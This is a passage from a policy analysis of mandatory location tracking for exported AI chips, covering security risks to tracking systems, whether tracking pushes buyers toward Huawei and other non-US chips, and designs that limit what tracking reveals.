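O'Gara and colleagues, who see promise in hardware controls, share opponents' concern about attacks. They think the controls may have to withstand attackers with a state's resources.

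### What could attackers target?

A thief who copies a list of data centres can't use it to stop any chips, although the list may help someone else plan an attack. The table separates the worst outcomes for a system that only observes chips from those for a system that can also disable them.

| Target | Worst result if the system only observes | Worst result if it can also disable chips | Does the target exist without mandatory tracking? |
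|---|---|---|---|
| Agent on the operator's server | An attacker takes over the server | The same | Often, because many operators already run monitoring software |
| Landmark servers | Honest chips fail their checks, or smuggled chips pass | Chips stop across a whole region | No |
| Central record of locations | An attacker learns where chips are and who uses them | The attacker also knows whose chips to stop | Partly, in vendors' sales and monitoring records |
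| Vendor's signing keys | Chips accept malicious firmware | The attacker can also forge commands to stop, if the design uses them | Yes |

A landmark server needs very little access to a chip, so if the check is carefully written, someone who hijacks the server will have almost nothing to exploit. The hijacker could still delay or ignore replies, or an outsider could flood the landmarks with traffic until they stopped responding. Because there are only a few hundred landmarks worldwide, an attack on a few could make thousands of chips fail the check at once even though they are where they should be. BIS would probably notice the pattern, but smugglers could move chips while it dealt with the false alarms.

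The central record would be more useful to a spy, because an operator can't move a data centre once its location is stolen, though it can replace a stolen password in minutes. If the record also listed firmware versions, hackers could use it to find machines with known flaws. Altering the record could harm an individual company even more. If someone changed the approved site of 1,000 chips from Frankfurt to Madrid, their lawful owner would look like a smuggler at the next check.

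Someone who stole the vendor's firmware key could sign malicious firmware that chips would accept as genuine, but would still need a way to install it. The key that certifies new chips would be more useful to smugglers, who could use it to make another computer pass for a real AI chip.

Attackers may not need to steal a key if the cryptography behind it is weak. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, announced that the companies had found weaknesses in some cryptography already in use, but it did not name the algorithms. If a chip relied on one of those algorithms, a software update might not fix the problem, because manufacturers build some keys permanently into the hardware.

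If chips needed regular permission to run, an attacker could stop them without any key by keeping the permission servers offline. Criminals already use ransomware to similarly disrupt ordinary companies. An attacker who stole a permission key could instead use it to keep chips running.

### Can a read-only agent be dangerous?

The agent is a particular concern because it runs on the servers that hold customers' models and data. Its code is published, so outsiders can check that it is meant to be read-only, but a bug may let an attacker make it do something else.

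Nvidia's *Releases* lists a change in version 1.3 to prevent SQL injection, in which an attacker hides database commands inside an ordinary request. The agent keeps recent measurements in a small database on the server, so an attacker might have been able to read or alter them before the change.

An outsider would have had trouble reaching the agent's interface on an ordinary server. Nvidia's *Configuration* shows that the interface there accepts requests only from the same machine by default. However, the guide's example for Kubernetes, software that clouds use to manage large numbers of servers, opens the interface to the network.

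A more serious flaw in DCGM Exporter, a related Nvidia tool, shows that software that only observes a machine can still interrupt it. *CVE-2026-47483* (2026), published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, explains that an attacker could overload the tool with requests without logging in, which could cause an outage and disclose some information. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-47483* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 8.2 out of 10 but lists no effect on integrity, so an attacker couldn't use it to change data.

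A malicious update to the agent would be worse. Nvidia tells administrators to install and update the agent as root, the account with full control of a server. An attacker who slipped code into an official update could take over every server that installed it. At eight GPUs per server, the 100,000 GPUs in Fleet Intelligence would be spread across about 12,500 servers. Nvidia publishes a checksum, a short string computed from the file, so that customers can detect a damaged download. But an attacker who could replace the file on Nvidia's site could probably replace the checksum too.

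Most of what the agent does is unrelated to location. By default, it sends health data every minute but runs attestation only once a day. An agent that only handled attestation would need much less code and fewer outside components, leaving attackers less to exploit.

### The theft of Nvidia's certificates

In February 2022, the hacking group Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia and claimed to have taken a terabyte of data. The 20 gigabytes it released included two code-signing certificates, according to HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware*. Nvidia had used the certificates to show that Windows software came from the company and was unaltered. Anyone with the leaked files could sign a program in Nvidia's name.

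The certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018, but Windows still accepted them for drivers. Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware* reports that security researcher Bill Demirkapi drew attention to this, and that a few hours later another researcher, Florian Roth, found malware signed with the certificates. The signed files included Mimikatz, which steals passwords. *Nvidia hackers release code-signing certificates that malware can abuse* explains that the certificates could get malicious code into the kernel, the core of the operating system, only on older versions of Windows, but could also help malware evade some security products.

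The thieves didn't gain control of any GPUs this way, because the certificates were for Windows software, not chip firmware. But the theft shows that Nvidia can lose signing keys, and that an expired key remains dangerous for as long as machines accept it. Revocation, which tells machines to stop trusting a certificate, can come late. Sophos' *Signed driver malware moves up the software trust chain* points out that Microsoft revokes a driver certificate only after somebody notices and reports malware that uses it.

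A stolen firmware key could be harder to deal with. A chip that checks its own firmware may need an update before it rejects the stolen key, and old chips may no longer receive updates. This supports the Center's concern about outdated products, but the problem exists even without tracking. Attestation could even help by showing operators which chips still need the update, although anyone who stole the results would learn this too.

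### Salt Typhoon

Since 1994, US law has required telephone companies to build systems that let the authorities intercept calls with a court order. In October 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese state hackers known as Salt Typhoon had broken into several carriers and might have reached these systems. The following month, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said the hackers had stolen call records and copied information that law enforcement had requested under court orders. The hackers had also compromised the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. By the end of December, the White House had counted nine affected carriers. China denied involvement.

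A foreign intelligence service could use such requests to learn which of its agents the FBI was watching. A log of failed chip checks could be just as useful to smugglers, who would learn which shipments BIS suspected and which smuggling methods it had missed.

But nobody has publicly shown that the hackers got in through the interception systems. Later government advisories describe the hackers exploiting known flaws in routers and other network equipment. A White House official said that at one carrier a single administrator account had access to more than 100,000 routers. Salt Typhoon is good evidence that spies will seek out records a government has required companies to keep, and weaker evidence that the required equipment lets them in. The breach also involved some private conversations, whereas a location check carries none of the customer's data.

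### How much of the risk is new?

Supporters of tracking can fairly say that AI chips already have signed firmware, attestation keys and many flaws. An advisory from ADGM, Abu Dhabi's international financial centre, lists several 2026 vulnerabilities in Nvidia's drivers and vGPU software, including some that might let an attacker run code. Operators have to fix these whether or not Congress requires tracking. A timed check that used the chip's existing key would add only a little code to already large and imperfect software.

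The added risk therefore depends on the operator and the design. A daily location check would add few weaknesses for a company that already sends Nvidia its telemetry, but a company that had kept its servers free of outside monitoring would take on a new program and a new connection. For both, a government record of every chip's location and user would be a new target that they couldn't protect themselves. An off switch would add a far more serious risk, because an attack on the tracking system could then stop their work.

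A new connection would add the most risk at isolated sites, and the June text lets Commerce accept audits instead of requiring one. The offline mode of Nvidia's agent would let someone inspect the measurements before they left the building, but the measurements can't prove where the machine is, so an auditor would still have to visit.

Customers who use confidential computing may also need another method, because Nvidia's installation guide limits the agent's attestation to machines that aren't in confidential computing mode. If a bank had to turn off confidential computing to pass a tracking check, its data would be less secure.

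Huizenga's June text protects against some of these risks. Commerce must prioritise confidentiality and cybersecurity when it develops enhanced mechanisms, and it must estimate how much it would cost to tamper with or disable chips on a large scale. The estimate would help show whether a design creates a cheap way to attack many customers at once.

But these duties don't apply to the first set of rules, due within a year of enactment. For those rules, Commerce must consult security experts and use techniques that are feasible when the Act becomes law, which should discourage experimental designs. The text also says that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a mechanism that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. As with kill switches, this doesn't prohibit Commerce from requiring such a mechanism. Commerce could still choose to apply the stricter security review to the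 first rules.

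## Does mandatory tracking push buyers toward non-US chips?

Mandatory tracking has probably not pushed many buyers toward non-US chips yet. Nobody appears to have identified a buyer outside China that gave up American chips because of tracking, and few buyers could find enough good alternatives. China's government has used fears of tracking to discourage purchases from Nvidia, but it also had other reasons to discourage them. The risk will grow if Nvidia's foreign rivals improve, or if tracking develops into a way to switch chips off.

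### The industry's claim

Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), an American trade group, argues most fully that mandatory tracking would push buyers toward non-US chips, in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*. He thinks a mandate would make Washington appear to be tightening its control over American AI technology. Some countries are already replacing American software with open-source alternatives. In his view, if the Act passed, Chinese companies would advertise their chips as tracking-free, and American allies would have to choose between a faster American product and a Chinese one that seemed more private.

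The Semiconductor Industry Association has broader objections. In July 2025, it joined TechNet and other groups in warning the House Foreign Affairs Committee by letter that tracking could "come at too great a cost and without achieving its stated goals", according to Transformer. The groups wanted a review of technical feasibility before Congress legislated. Lost customers would be one of the costs, but the quoted passages include no estimate of how many the groups expected to lose.

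Flynn calls allies' concerns about American technology "unfounded", so his argument is about what buyers believe and could be right even if tracking never harmed anyone. He also accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify where chips are, and objects only to the government requiring it. Part of his complaint is out of date because the draft he criticised mentioned workload verification, which the June text no longer names.

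For a buyer to switch because of tracking, it has to notice the tracking, mind it, have an alternative and be able to afford the change. Suppose that 90% of foreign buyers notice, half of those mind, a fifth of those can get a suitable non-US chip, and 30% of those can bear the cost:

share that switches = 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 2.7%

If the alternatives improved so that 60% of the unhappy buyers could get one and 60% of those could afford it, the share would rise to about 16%, even if nobody's opinion of tracking changed. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why the supply of rival chips matters as much as buyers' feelings about surveillance.

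### What happened in China

The H20 was a data-centre chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with US export rules. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for it, which stopped sales to China. In mid-July the government told Nvidia that it would grant licences. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged backdoors.

Nvidia denied the allegation within days. PC Gamer's *'There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor,' says Nvidia* attributes the suspicion partly to American politicians' demands that Nvidia add tracking devices. The denial didn't help much. On 10 August, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster called the H20 unsafe, outdated and bad for the environment. Two days later, Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had discouraged companies from using the chip, especially for government work. In September, according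 to the Financial Times, the regulator told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China.

American policy changed again in December 2025, when President Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The following month, BIS began considering licence applications case by case. Washington approved ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, but Beijing restricted imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

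The table gives Nvidia's sales to China of H20s in 2025 and of licensed chips from the H200's family, Hopper, in 2026.

| Quarter ended | Sales to China | US policy | Chinese policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | About $4.6 billion | Sales allowed until the licence rule in April | No public objection on security grounds |
| July 2025 | None | Sales blocked until mid-July, then a promise of licences | The summons came four days after the quarter ended |
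| October 2025 | About $50 million | Some licences available | Officials discouraged purchases |
| October 2026 | $2.4 billion | Case-by-case licences for the H200 | Limited imports allowed |

Licensed sales to China made up about 2.2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for that quarter.

Even those sales have now stopped. On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, who was running Nvidia during Jensen Huang's brief absence, told investors that it was no longer shipping Hopper chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She didn't explain why. Nvidia's chair, Harvey Jones, said the board recognised that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). He could have been referring to the US or the Chinese government.

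### Was tracking the reason?

The American export ban explains the first collapse in sales. Nvidia sold no H20s to China in the July 2025 quarter. Tracking fears can't have caused that, because Beijing first raised them officially when its regulator summoned the company, after the quarter had ended.

The next quarter's weak sales are harder to explain. Washington had started granting licences, so Chinese officials' discouragement of purchases probably mattered a great deal, and they had cited tracking and remote disablement as reasons. But they had at least two other motives. The Financial Times reported that some Chinese leaders were insulted when the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said in July that the United States wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. Beijing also wanted companies to buy Chinese chips. In November 2025 Reuters reported that the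 government had told state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips, which excludes all foreign chips, whether or not they can be tracked.

Events in 2026 also suggest that tracking wasn't decisive. Nvidia had announced its Fleet Intelligence software in December 2025, so buyers had more reason than before to think about location checks. Yet several large Chinese internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reports that a Chinese university bought two for 437,350 yuan each (about $60,000), and that by late October the quoted price of an eight-chip H200 server in mainland China was roughly three times its level a year earlier. Quoted prices don't show that sales took place, but an increase that large suggests customers weren't avoiding the H200.

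Meanwhile, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing hadn't approved large-scale imports, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). At $30,000 each, half of what the university paid, they would be worth $18 billion, more than seven times Nvidia's licensed sales to China that quarter. Chinese companies wanted the chips, but the article links the stockpile to Beijing's reluctance to depend more on American technology.

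ITI could fairly reply that a pretext still matters. American tracking proposals gave Chinese officials a security argument for something they may have wanted to do anyway, which they could present to their own companies and to other countries. CSIS expects Beijing to describe even limited tracking as American overreach, much as it used earlier export controls to justify heavy investment in Chinese chip makers such as Biren and Moore Threads. Tracking may therefore help a government that already wants to exclude American chips, but that doesn't mean it will drive away a government that wants to buy them.

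The Beijing analyst Zhang Xiaorong argues in China's state-run Global Times that Nvidia's new board committee on export controls may lead the company to restrict itself and gradually lose its competitive edge (Tao and Chi, 2026, *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel*). He was talking about compliance in general, not about location checks.

### What could a buyer use instead?

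Buyers can't avoid a US mandate by switching from Nvidia to another American supplier, because AMD's data-centre GPUs and other American AI chips would fall under the same export categories. The main alternatives are Chinese, though a few companies in South Korea, Europe and Israel also design AI chips.

Huawei's Ascend 910C, its main AI chip in 2025, is fairly close to Nvidia's H200 on paper but well behind the newer B300. The speeds below are approximate maximums for 16-bit arithmetic, a common format in AI training, and real jobs rarely reach them.

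| Chip | Designer | Trillion operations per second | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | Nvidia, United States | 2,250 | 288 GB |
| H200 | Nvidia, United States | 990 | 141 GB |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei, China | 780 | 128 GB |
| RNGD | FuriosaAI, South Korea | 256 | 48 GB |

Huawei makes up for slower chips by connecting more of them, which takes more electricity, cabling and floor space. FuriosaAI's chip uses far less power than the others and is meant for running models, not training the largest ones.

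Supply is a bigger obstacle than speed. Jeffrey Kessler, a senior US export official, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei disputes that it is so far behind, and according to Bloomberg it planned to make about 600,000 of its main chip, the 910C, in 2026. Even if Huawei met that target, those chips would add less computing power than the roughly 600,000 Nvidia H200s already stuck in Hong Kong warehouses. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's 2026 output would provide about 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia's.

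Most of those chips will probably stay in China, where demand already exceeds supply. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Huawei had offered quantities in the low thousands to potential customers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, but hadn't completed any deals. Foreign buyers also face a legal risk. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate US export controls, because Huawei had probably relied on American technology to make them. A Gulf cloud company that bought Huawei chips to avoid American supervision might therefore come under closer US scrutiny.

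CSIS thinks European and Israeli chip makers could benefit by presenting themselves as neutral, even if their products aren't technically better. But by its own figures, designing a leading AI chip costs more than $500 million on one recent generation of manufacturing technology and over $700 million on the next. A new supplier would also need factory capacity, most likely at TSMC, and memory, which is already in short supply. Because chip factories rely on American tools and software, US export rules can cover some foreign-designed chips too. A neutral supplier would therefore take years to establish, and Washington might still have some control over it.

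### The cost of leaving Nvidia

Developers have used CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, to write software for its chips since 2007. Popular AI frameworks hide much of CUDA from ordinary users, so a company that runs a standard open model may be able to move it to another chip in days or weeks. A company that trains large models with its own finely tuned code has much more to rewrite and test. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's chips but returned to Nvidia's after persistent technical problems. According to the report, DeepSeek still used Huawei's chips to run the model.

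In *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, Kerravala (2026) argues that Nvidia's advantage has always come from the systems, software and supply chain around its chips, rather than the chips themselves. He reports that the largest cloud companies put Nvidia's latest system, Vera Rubin, into production in about a month, half the time they had needed for an earlier generation. A company that switched would lose its familiarity with Nvidia's systems as well as the chips. But AI coding tools are probably making it cheaper to move software between chips, so this obstacle may shrink.

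A rough example shows how strongly a buyer would have to dislike tracking. Suppose an operator plans to buy 8,000 Nvidia chips at $30,000 each, for $240 million. A foreign alternative costs $20,000 but is half as fast and uses just as much power. The operator would then need 16,000 of them, at a cost of $320 million. The additional chips would draw about 10 megawatts, which at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour comes to $28 million over four years. Fifty engineers at $250,000 each would spend a year moving the software, for another $12.5 million:

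extra cost of switching = $80 million + $28 million + $12.5 million ≈ $120 million

That is half the price of the original order. A commercial operator is unlikely to pay it just to keep its fleet size and approximate location private, particularly if its competitors stay with Nvidia.

A government could reach a different answer. If it expected a foreign shutdown to cost it $10 billion, it would break even on switching if tracked chips made a shutdown 1.2 percentage points more likely. Tracking alone can't stop a chip, so a well-informed government might put the increase close to zero. But if the rules later allowed an off switch, or if officials didn't believe assurances that there wasn't one, they could easily put the increase above 1.2 points. Buyers' fear of remote disablement is therefore a much bigger commercial threat to American companies than their dislike of location reports.

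### Has anyone outside China switched?

Malaysia came closest to a public move toward non-US chips. On 19 May 2025 a deputy minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced a national AI project that would use 3,000 Huawei Ascend chips by 2026. The government distanced itself from the announcement the next day. Tracking is an unlikely explanation for the project, because Senator Cotton had introduced the Chip Security Act only days earlier and the minister had presented the project as a way to build Malaysia's own AI capacity. The quick retreat suggests that Malaysia was at least as worried about upsetting the United States as about depending on it.

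In South Korea, the electronics group LG chose FuriosaAI's chips in 2025 to run its own AI models. FuriosaAI attributed the decision to performance and energy use. This shows that non-US chips can win orders for particular jobs, but tracking had no obvious part in LG's decision.

### Satellites after 1999

Critics of new export rules often cite what happened to American satellite makers. In 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed, and two American companies, Loral and Hughes, helped investigate. Congress worried that they had also helped China improve its missiles, so it moved commercial satellites onto the list of military goods, effective March 1999. Exporters then needed State Department approval for satellites, parts and technical discussions with customers.

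American companies then lost a large part of the satellite market. Their share of world satellite manufacturing revenue fell from about 63% in the late 1990s to about 41% by 2007, according to the Satellite Industry Association. The Economist, using a different count, reported in 2008 that the share had fallen from 83% to 50%. A European manufacturer, later called Thales Alenia Space, developed satellites without controlled American parts and marketed them as "ITAR-free", after the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which contain the military list. ITI predicts that Chinese companies will sell tracking-free chips, which would be almost the same strategy.

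There is disagreement over how much of the decline the rules caused. Telecom companies ordered far fewer satellites after the stock market crash of 2000. The late 1990s were also an unusually good period for American manufacturers, which were building dozens of satellites for the Iridium and Globalstar telephone networks. European companies had meanwhile merged and improved their products.

A 2007 survey for the US Air Force gives a sense of scale. Companies estimated that the rules had cost them about $2.4 billion in foreign sales from 2003 to 2006, or roughly $600 million a year. World satellite manufacturing revenue was about $10 billion a year at the time, so a fall of 22 percentage points in market share was worth about $2.2 billion a year. By the companies' own estimates, then, the export rules accounted for perhaps a quarter of the decline. (The survey covered the wider space industry,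 and companies that dislike a rule have a reason to exaggerate its cost.)

Satellites differ from AI chips in two ways. The 1999 rules made buying an American satellite slow and uncertain, whereas tracking would add a condition to chip sales that BIS had already approved. Satellite buyers also had a good European alternative from the start. Even so, it was hard to avoid American parts completely. In 2013 an American supplier, Aeroflex, agreed to pay $8 million to settle charges that included misclassifying parts used in supposedly ITAR-free satellites, and Thales Alenia stopped offering ITAR-free satellites.

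Congress allowed the government to relax the rules in 2013, and most commercial satellites came off the military list the following year. If the Chip Security Act drove buyers away, Congress might be just as slow to respond.

### Cloud computing after Snowden

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting data from large American internet companies. Many people expected foreign customers to leave. That August, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, forecast that American cloud companies would lose $22 billion to $35 billion over three years. He assumed they would lose 10% of the foreign market for the low estimate and 20% for the high one. He cited a survey in which 10% of non-US respondents said they had cancelled a project with an American provider. James Staten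 of the research firm Forrester thought total losses could reach $180 billion by 2016, because American customers might leave too.

Revenue at Amazon's cloud business, the largest in the world, grew from $3.1 billion in 2013 to $12.2 billion in 2016. This doesn't strictly disprove Castro's forecast, since he predicted lost growth, and Amazon might have grown even faster without Snowden's leaks. Market shares are stronger evidence against it. According to Synergy Research Group, European cloud companies' share of their own market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022, when American companies dominated it. If distrust of American surveillance led some Europeans to choose local providers, price and quality had a much larger effect in favor of American ones.

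Some American companies lost business after the Snowden disclosures. The German government announced in 2014 that it would end a contract with Verizon, partly because of the disclosures. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, reported in November 2013 that orders from China had fallen by 18%, and an executive acknowledged that the disclosures played some part. Reuters later found that the number of Cisco products on a Chinese central government purchasing list fell from 60 in 2012 to none by late 2014. But Chinese products gained places on the list over the same period, so protectionism could also explain the change.

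After Snowden's 2013 revelations, American suppliers lost sales mainly in China, where the government already wanted to replace them, while most customers elsewhere complained and kept buying. Nvidia's experience so far has been similar. Snowden had revealed the collection of people's messages, which is far more intrusive than checking where a chip is. But this doesn't mean foreign customers will accept anything. Cloud customers in 2013 didn't face an off switch, and Europe wants digital independence more now than it did then.

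### Could tracking increase sales?

Supporters hope BIS would approve larger shipments of tracked chips, which would also mean more sales for American companies. Huizenga's June text is a small step in this direction. It would require Commerce to report to Congress within 210 days of enactment with any recommendations for making export rules more flexible for chips that have security mechanisms. Commerce's later reports on enhanced mechanisms would also have to include any such recommendations. Commerce would also have to develop incentives for the industry to adopt the mechanisms.

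These recommendations wouldn't bind BIS, though. The case for higher sales would be much stronger if the law required something specific, such as a decision within 30 days for any company whose chips had passed every check for a year.

Early comments on Fleet Intelligence give supporters of tracking some encouragement. The hardware supplier who told Martin he would gladly use it to get his customers' orders approved saw tracking as a condition of getting chips rather than a reason to buy elsewhere. But he is only one American salesman with customers in Malaysia, and a foreign ministry choosing a supplier for its defence computers may see tracking differently.

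The H20 affair also suggests that rejecting the Chip Security Act won't make suspicion of US chips disappear. Nvidia wasn't subject to any tracking mandate when Beijing accused it in July 2025, and the company's denial didn't settle the matter. A published, narrow check that outsiders could inspect might reassure some buyers more than a company's word. It would work only for buyers willing to be reassured, which probably doesn't include the Chinese government.

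### The competitiveness waiver

Congress has anticipated that tracking might hurt American companies. The June text requires Commerce to assess every year how foreign AI chips compare with American ones, and allows it to waive any of the Act's requirements. Commerce would first have to consult the State, Defense and Energy departments and conclude that:

- chip security mechanisms place an undue burden on American competitiveness
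- using them is inconsistent with US national security interests
- the government has used all its powers under the main export-control law, and they haven't adequately dealt with the volume of untracked foreign chips on the market

Commerce would need all three findings. It would also have to notify Congress at least 30 days in advance and provide a detailed quantitative analysis, though Congress wouldn't have to vote.

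The last finding would be especially hard to make. If Huawei began selling 100,000 chips a year in Southeast Asia to buyers who disliked American tracking, Commerce would have to show that its other powers, such as tighter limits on the equipment and memory Huawei needs, had failed before it could lift the tracking requirement there. By then many of those buyers would have built data centres around Huawei's products and rewritten their software, so lifting the requirement might not bring them back.

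The yearly assessment may also fail to detect buyers switching to foreign chips because of tracking. Commerce has to compare foreign and American chips, but the June text doesn't require it to find out why buyers chose one or the other. If Huawei's share rose, the assessment might not show whether the cause was tracking, lower prices or American licence delays. The text also doesn't require Commerce to publish the assessment.

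The June text already lets Commerce accept different mechanisms in different regions, so if buyers in one country objected to electronic checks, Commerce could replace them with annual audits there. It wouldn't need a waiver or 30 days' notice to Congress, although it might need to amend its own regulations. This is easier than justifying a waiver, so if Commerce wants to protect American sales, it will probably do this long before it seeks one.

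### What would show that buyers are switching?

Nvidia's revenue is a poor guide to whether tracking pushes buyers toward non-US chips. The company more than doubled its data-centre revenue in a year while selling very little in China, because demand elsewhere was so strong. When chips are scarce, Nvidia can replace a customer that leaves, so it could lose thousands of orders to Huawei because of tracking and still report record sales.

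Purchasing documents would be better evidence because they can record the reason for a choice. For example, a government's tender for a national cloud might exclude chips that report their location, or give extra points to chips that don't. It would also be good evidence if a company cancelled an Nvidia order and told its investors that tracking was the cause. Vague references to sovereignty would be weaker evidence, since they could equally be about export licences or cloud contracts.

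If Commerce applies the Act differently across countries, researchers could also use those differences to separate the effect of tracking from other causes. Suppose it requires electronic checks in one country and accepts annual declarations in a similar one next door. Over two years, the share of non-US chips in new data centres rises from 5% to 12% in the first country and from 5% to 9% in the second. Lower prices for non-US chips might explain why the share rose in both countries, but the extra 3 percentage points in the first is a reasonable first estimate of the effect of electronic checks. Researchers would have to make sure that the countries didn't also differ in how quickly BIS granted licences, because Commerce would probably impose stricter checks where it already had more concerns.

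Resale prices would be ambiguous evidence of how much buyers dislike tracking, because smugglers would also pay more for an untracked chip. A premium for untracked chips in Singapore could mean that honest companies value their privacy or that somebody plans to send the chips to China.

Nvidia's requirement that foreign neoclouds use Fleet Intelligence is the first real test, but it is less than a week old. The strongest recent complaints from foreign cloud companies are about losing Chinese customers, not about tracking. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports their objection that Nvidia's demand for at least 51% non-Chinese revenue "will definitely hurt business". If some of these companies now turn to Huawei, they may be trying to keep those customers, so it would be wrong to count their switch as a response to tracking.

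Over the next few months, the best evidence will come from foreign neoclouds with no Chinese customers, because they have fewer reasons besides monitoring to leave Nvidia. They can still buy from AMD without installing Fleet Intelligence. If several of them switched to AMD and cited monitoring as the reason, that would show that buyers object to tracking enough to change supplier, although the sales would stay with an American company. If a US mandate also covered AMD's chips, these buyers would have to accept tracking or look for non-US chips.

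## Which technical safeguards limit what tracking reveals?

A tracking system can show that exported chips haven't gone to China while revealing much less than an ordinary attestation report. It can record a yes or no instead of a location, check chips less often and delete the raw measurements within days. Cryptography can also hide which chip each answer came from. That would protect operators much better, but the enforcer could no longer tell whose chip was missing.

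### The least data that answers the question

BIS needs to know whether an exported chip is outside the region where export rules allow it. Brass and Aarne, in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, separate this problem from finding a chip's actual location. If BIS only wants to rule out China, for example, it doesn't need to know whether a chip is in Penang or Johor. They think a feature that answers the narrower question is probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible, while general geolocation still has unresolved problems.

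A smuggler won't let a chip report that it is in China, so BIS has to infer smuggling from a missing confirmation that the chip is in the region it was shipped to. If exporters have shipped 16,000 chips to a region, BIS needs 16,000 confirmations in the same period, each from a different genuine chip. If repeat confirmations counted, one chip in Kuala Lumpur could send all 16,000 while the other 15,999 ran in Shenzhen.

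Data minimisation means collecting and keeping only the data needed for a purpose. EU law will require this of many products from December 2027. Here, a piece of data is unnecessary if BIS could still notice a missing chip without it. The table applies this test to the six items in a minimal report.

| Item | What the enforcer needs from it |
|---|---|
| Certificate | Proof that the chip is genuine and hasn't already answered |
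| Signed random number | Proof that the answer is new, and nothing afterwards |
| Firmware measurements | Whether anyone has altered the firmware |
| Network address | Nothing, once the message has arrived |
| Time | The month |
| Delay | Whether it was below the limit |

A limited-purpose attestation contains only the information in the right-hand column. For example, it might state that a genuine chip with unaltered firmware was outside China in January.

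### Yes-or-no answers about a region

The simplest way to produce such an answer is for the landmark server to measure the delay, compare it with a limit, record a yes and delete the measurement. This needs no new hardware, but the operator has to trust whoever runs the server to delete the data.

Petrie and colleagues suggest that the chip could measure its own location instead. It would send a message to a landmark without identifying itself, time the reply and calculate its maximum distance from the landmark. It would then sign a statement that it was "in an allowable area". BIS wouldn't receive even a rough location.

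BIS would have to trust the chip's clock, though. If an operator could make the clock run at half speed, a 30-millisecond reply would seem to take 15 milliseconds, and the chip would appear to be half as far away as it was. To prevent this, Petrie and colleagues would put the chip in a tamper-proof enclosure. Most current GPUs can't run the location protocol themselves. According to the unsigned design document *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the server's ordinary processor has to run it for them, and the operator controls that processor.

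A chip can also hide its exact location by delaying its reply. Suppose a chip in Kuala Lumpur could answer a local landmark in 3 milliseconds but waits another 12. The 15-millisecond reply proves only that the chip is within 1,500 km of the landmark. That still rules out Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, which is about 1,900 km away.

The same reply doesn't prove the chip is in Malaysia, since the circle also covers Singapore and parts of several other countries. If each of those countries had its own export rules, BIS would need a more precise answer. A narrow question therefore protects privacy only if the export rules are simple too.

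A data centre could also replace thousands of separate reports with a single signed statement that no chips are missing. Petrie and colleagues describe how it might prove that all the chips bought for it are still networked together.

### Fewer checks

BIS doesn't have to check every chip every day. If 1% of an operator's 16,000 chips have gone to China, the chance that a random sample of 300 includes at least one of them is:

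1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

One such sample a month would produce 900 reports in 90 days, compared with 1.44 million from daily checks. Small losses would take longer to find. If 16 chips were missing, one sample would have about a 26% chance of including at least one of them, and a year of monthly samples would have a 97% chance. The operator must not be able to predict which chips BIS will pick, or it could keep those and sell the rest.

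Avellar and Grunewald propose a sampling method that doesn't use a network. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the holders 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. A chip that arrives in time was probably in the country when BIS asked for it. BIS could lend the operator a replacement in the meantime.

Random mail-in inspections would disclose who holds a chip but not network addresses or power cuts. Avellar and Grunewald still rate them as more invasive than a timed check, and operators would probably tolerate only a few requests. Five requests a month would have about a 5% chance of revealing a loss if 1% of the chips were missing, and a 97% chance if half were missing. The inspections would therefore work best against smugglers who set up a shell company and disappear with its entire stock. CSET considers them less robust than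 timed checks.

Both kinds of sampling need a registry if BIS picks chips by serial number. Sampling reduces how much the log reveals about outages and moves, but it doesn't hide who owns which chips.

### Shorter records and separate maintenance data

Once a server has recorded that a chip passed a check, it could delete the address and the delay. It would have to keep data from failed checks a little longer. The unsigned design calls for comparing measurements over hours or days before flagging a chip, because a slow reply may only mean that the network was busy. Keeping data for up to one week would allow for this. If 16,000 chips reported daily, a thief who copied the log would get 112,000 reports, instead of 5.84 million under a one-year limit.

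Deleting old measurements makes enforcement harder. Brass and Aarne point out that a sudden change in a chip's usual response time may mean someone has moved it, but BIS can't spot a change without earlier measurements to compare. And if investigators discovered a smuggling ring in June, they couldn't look up where its chips had been in January.

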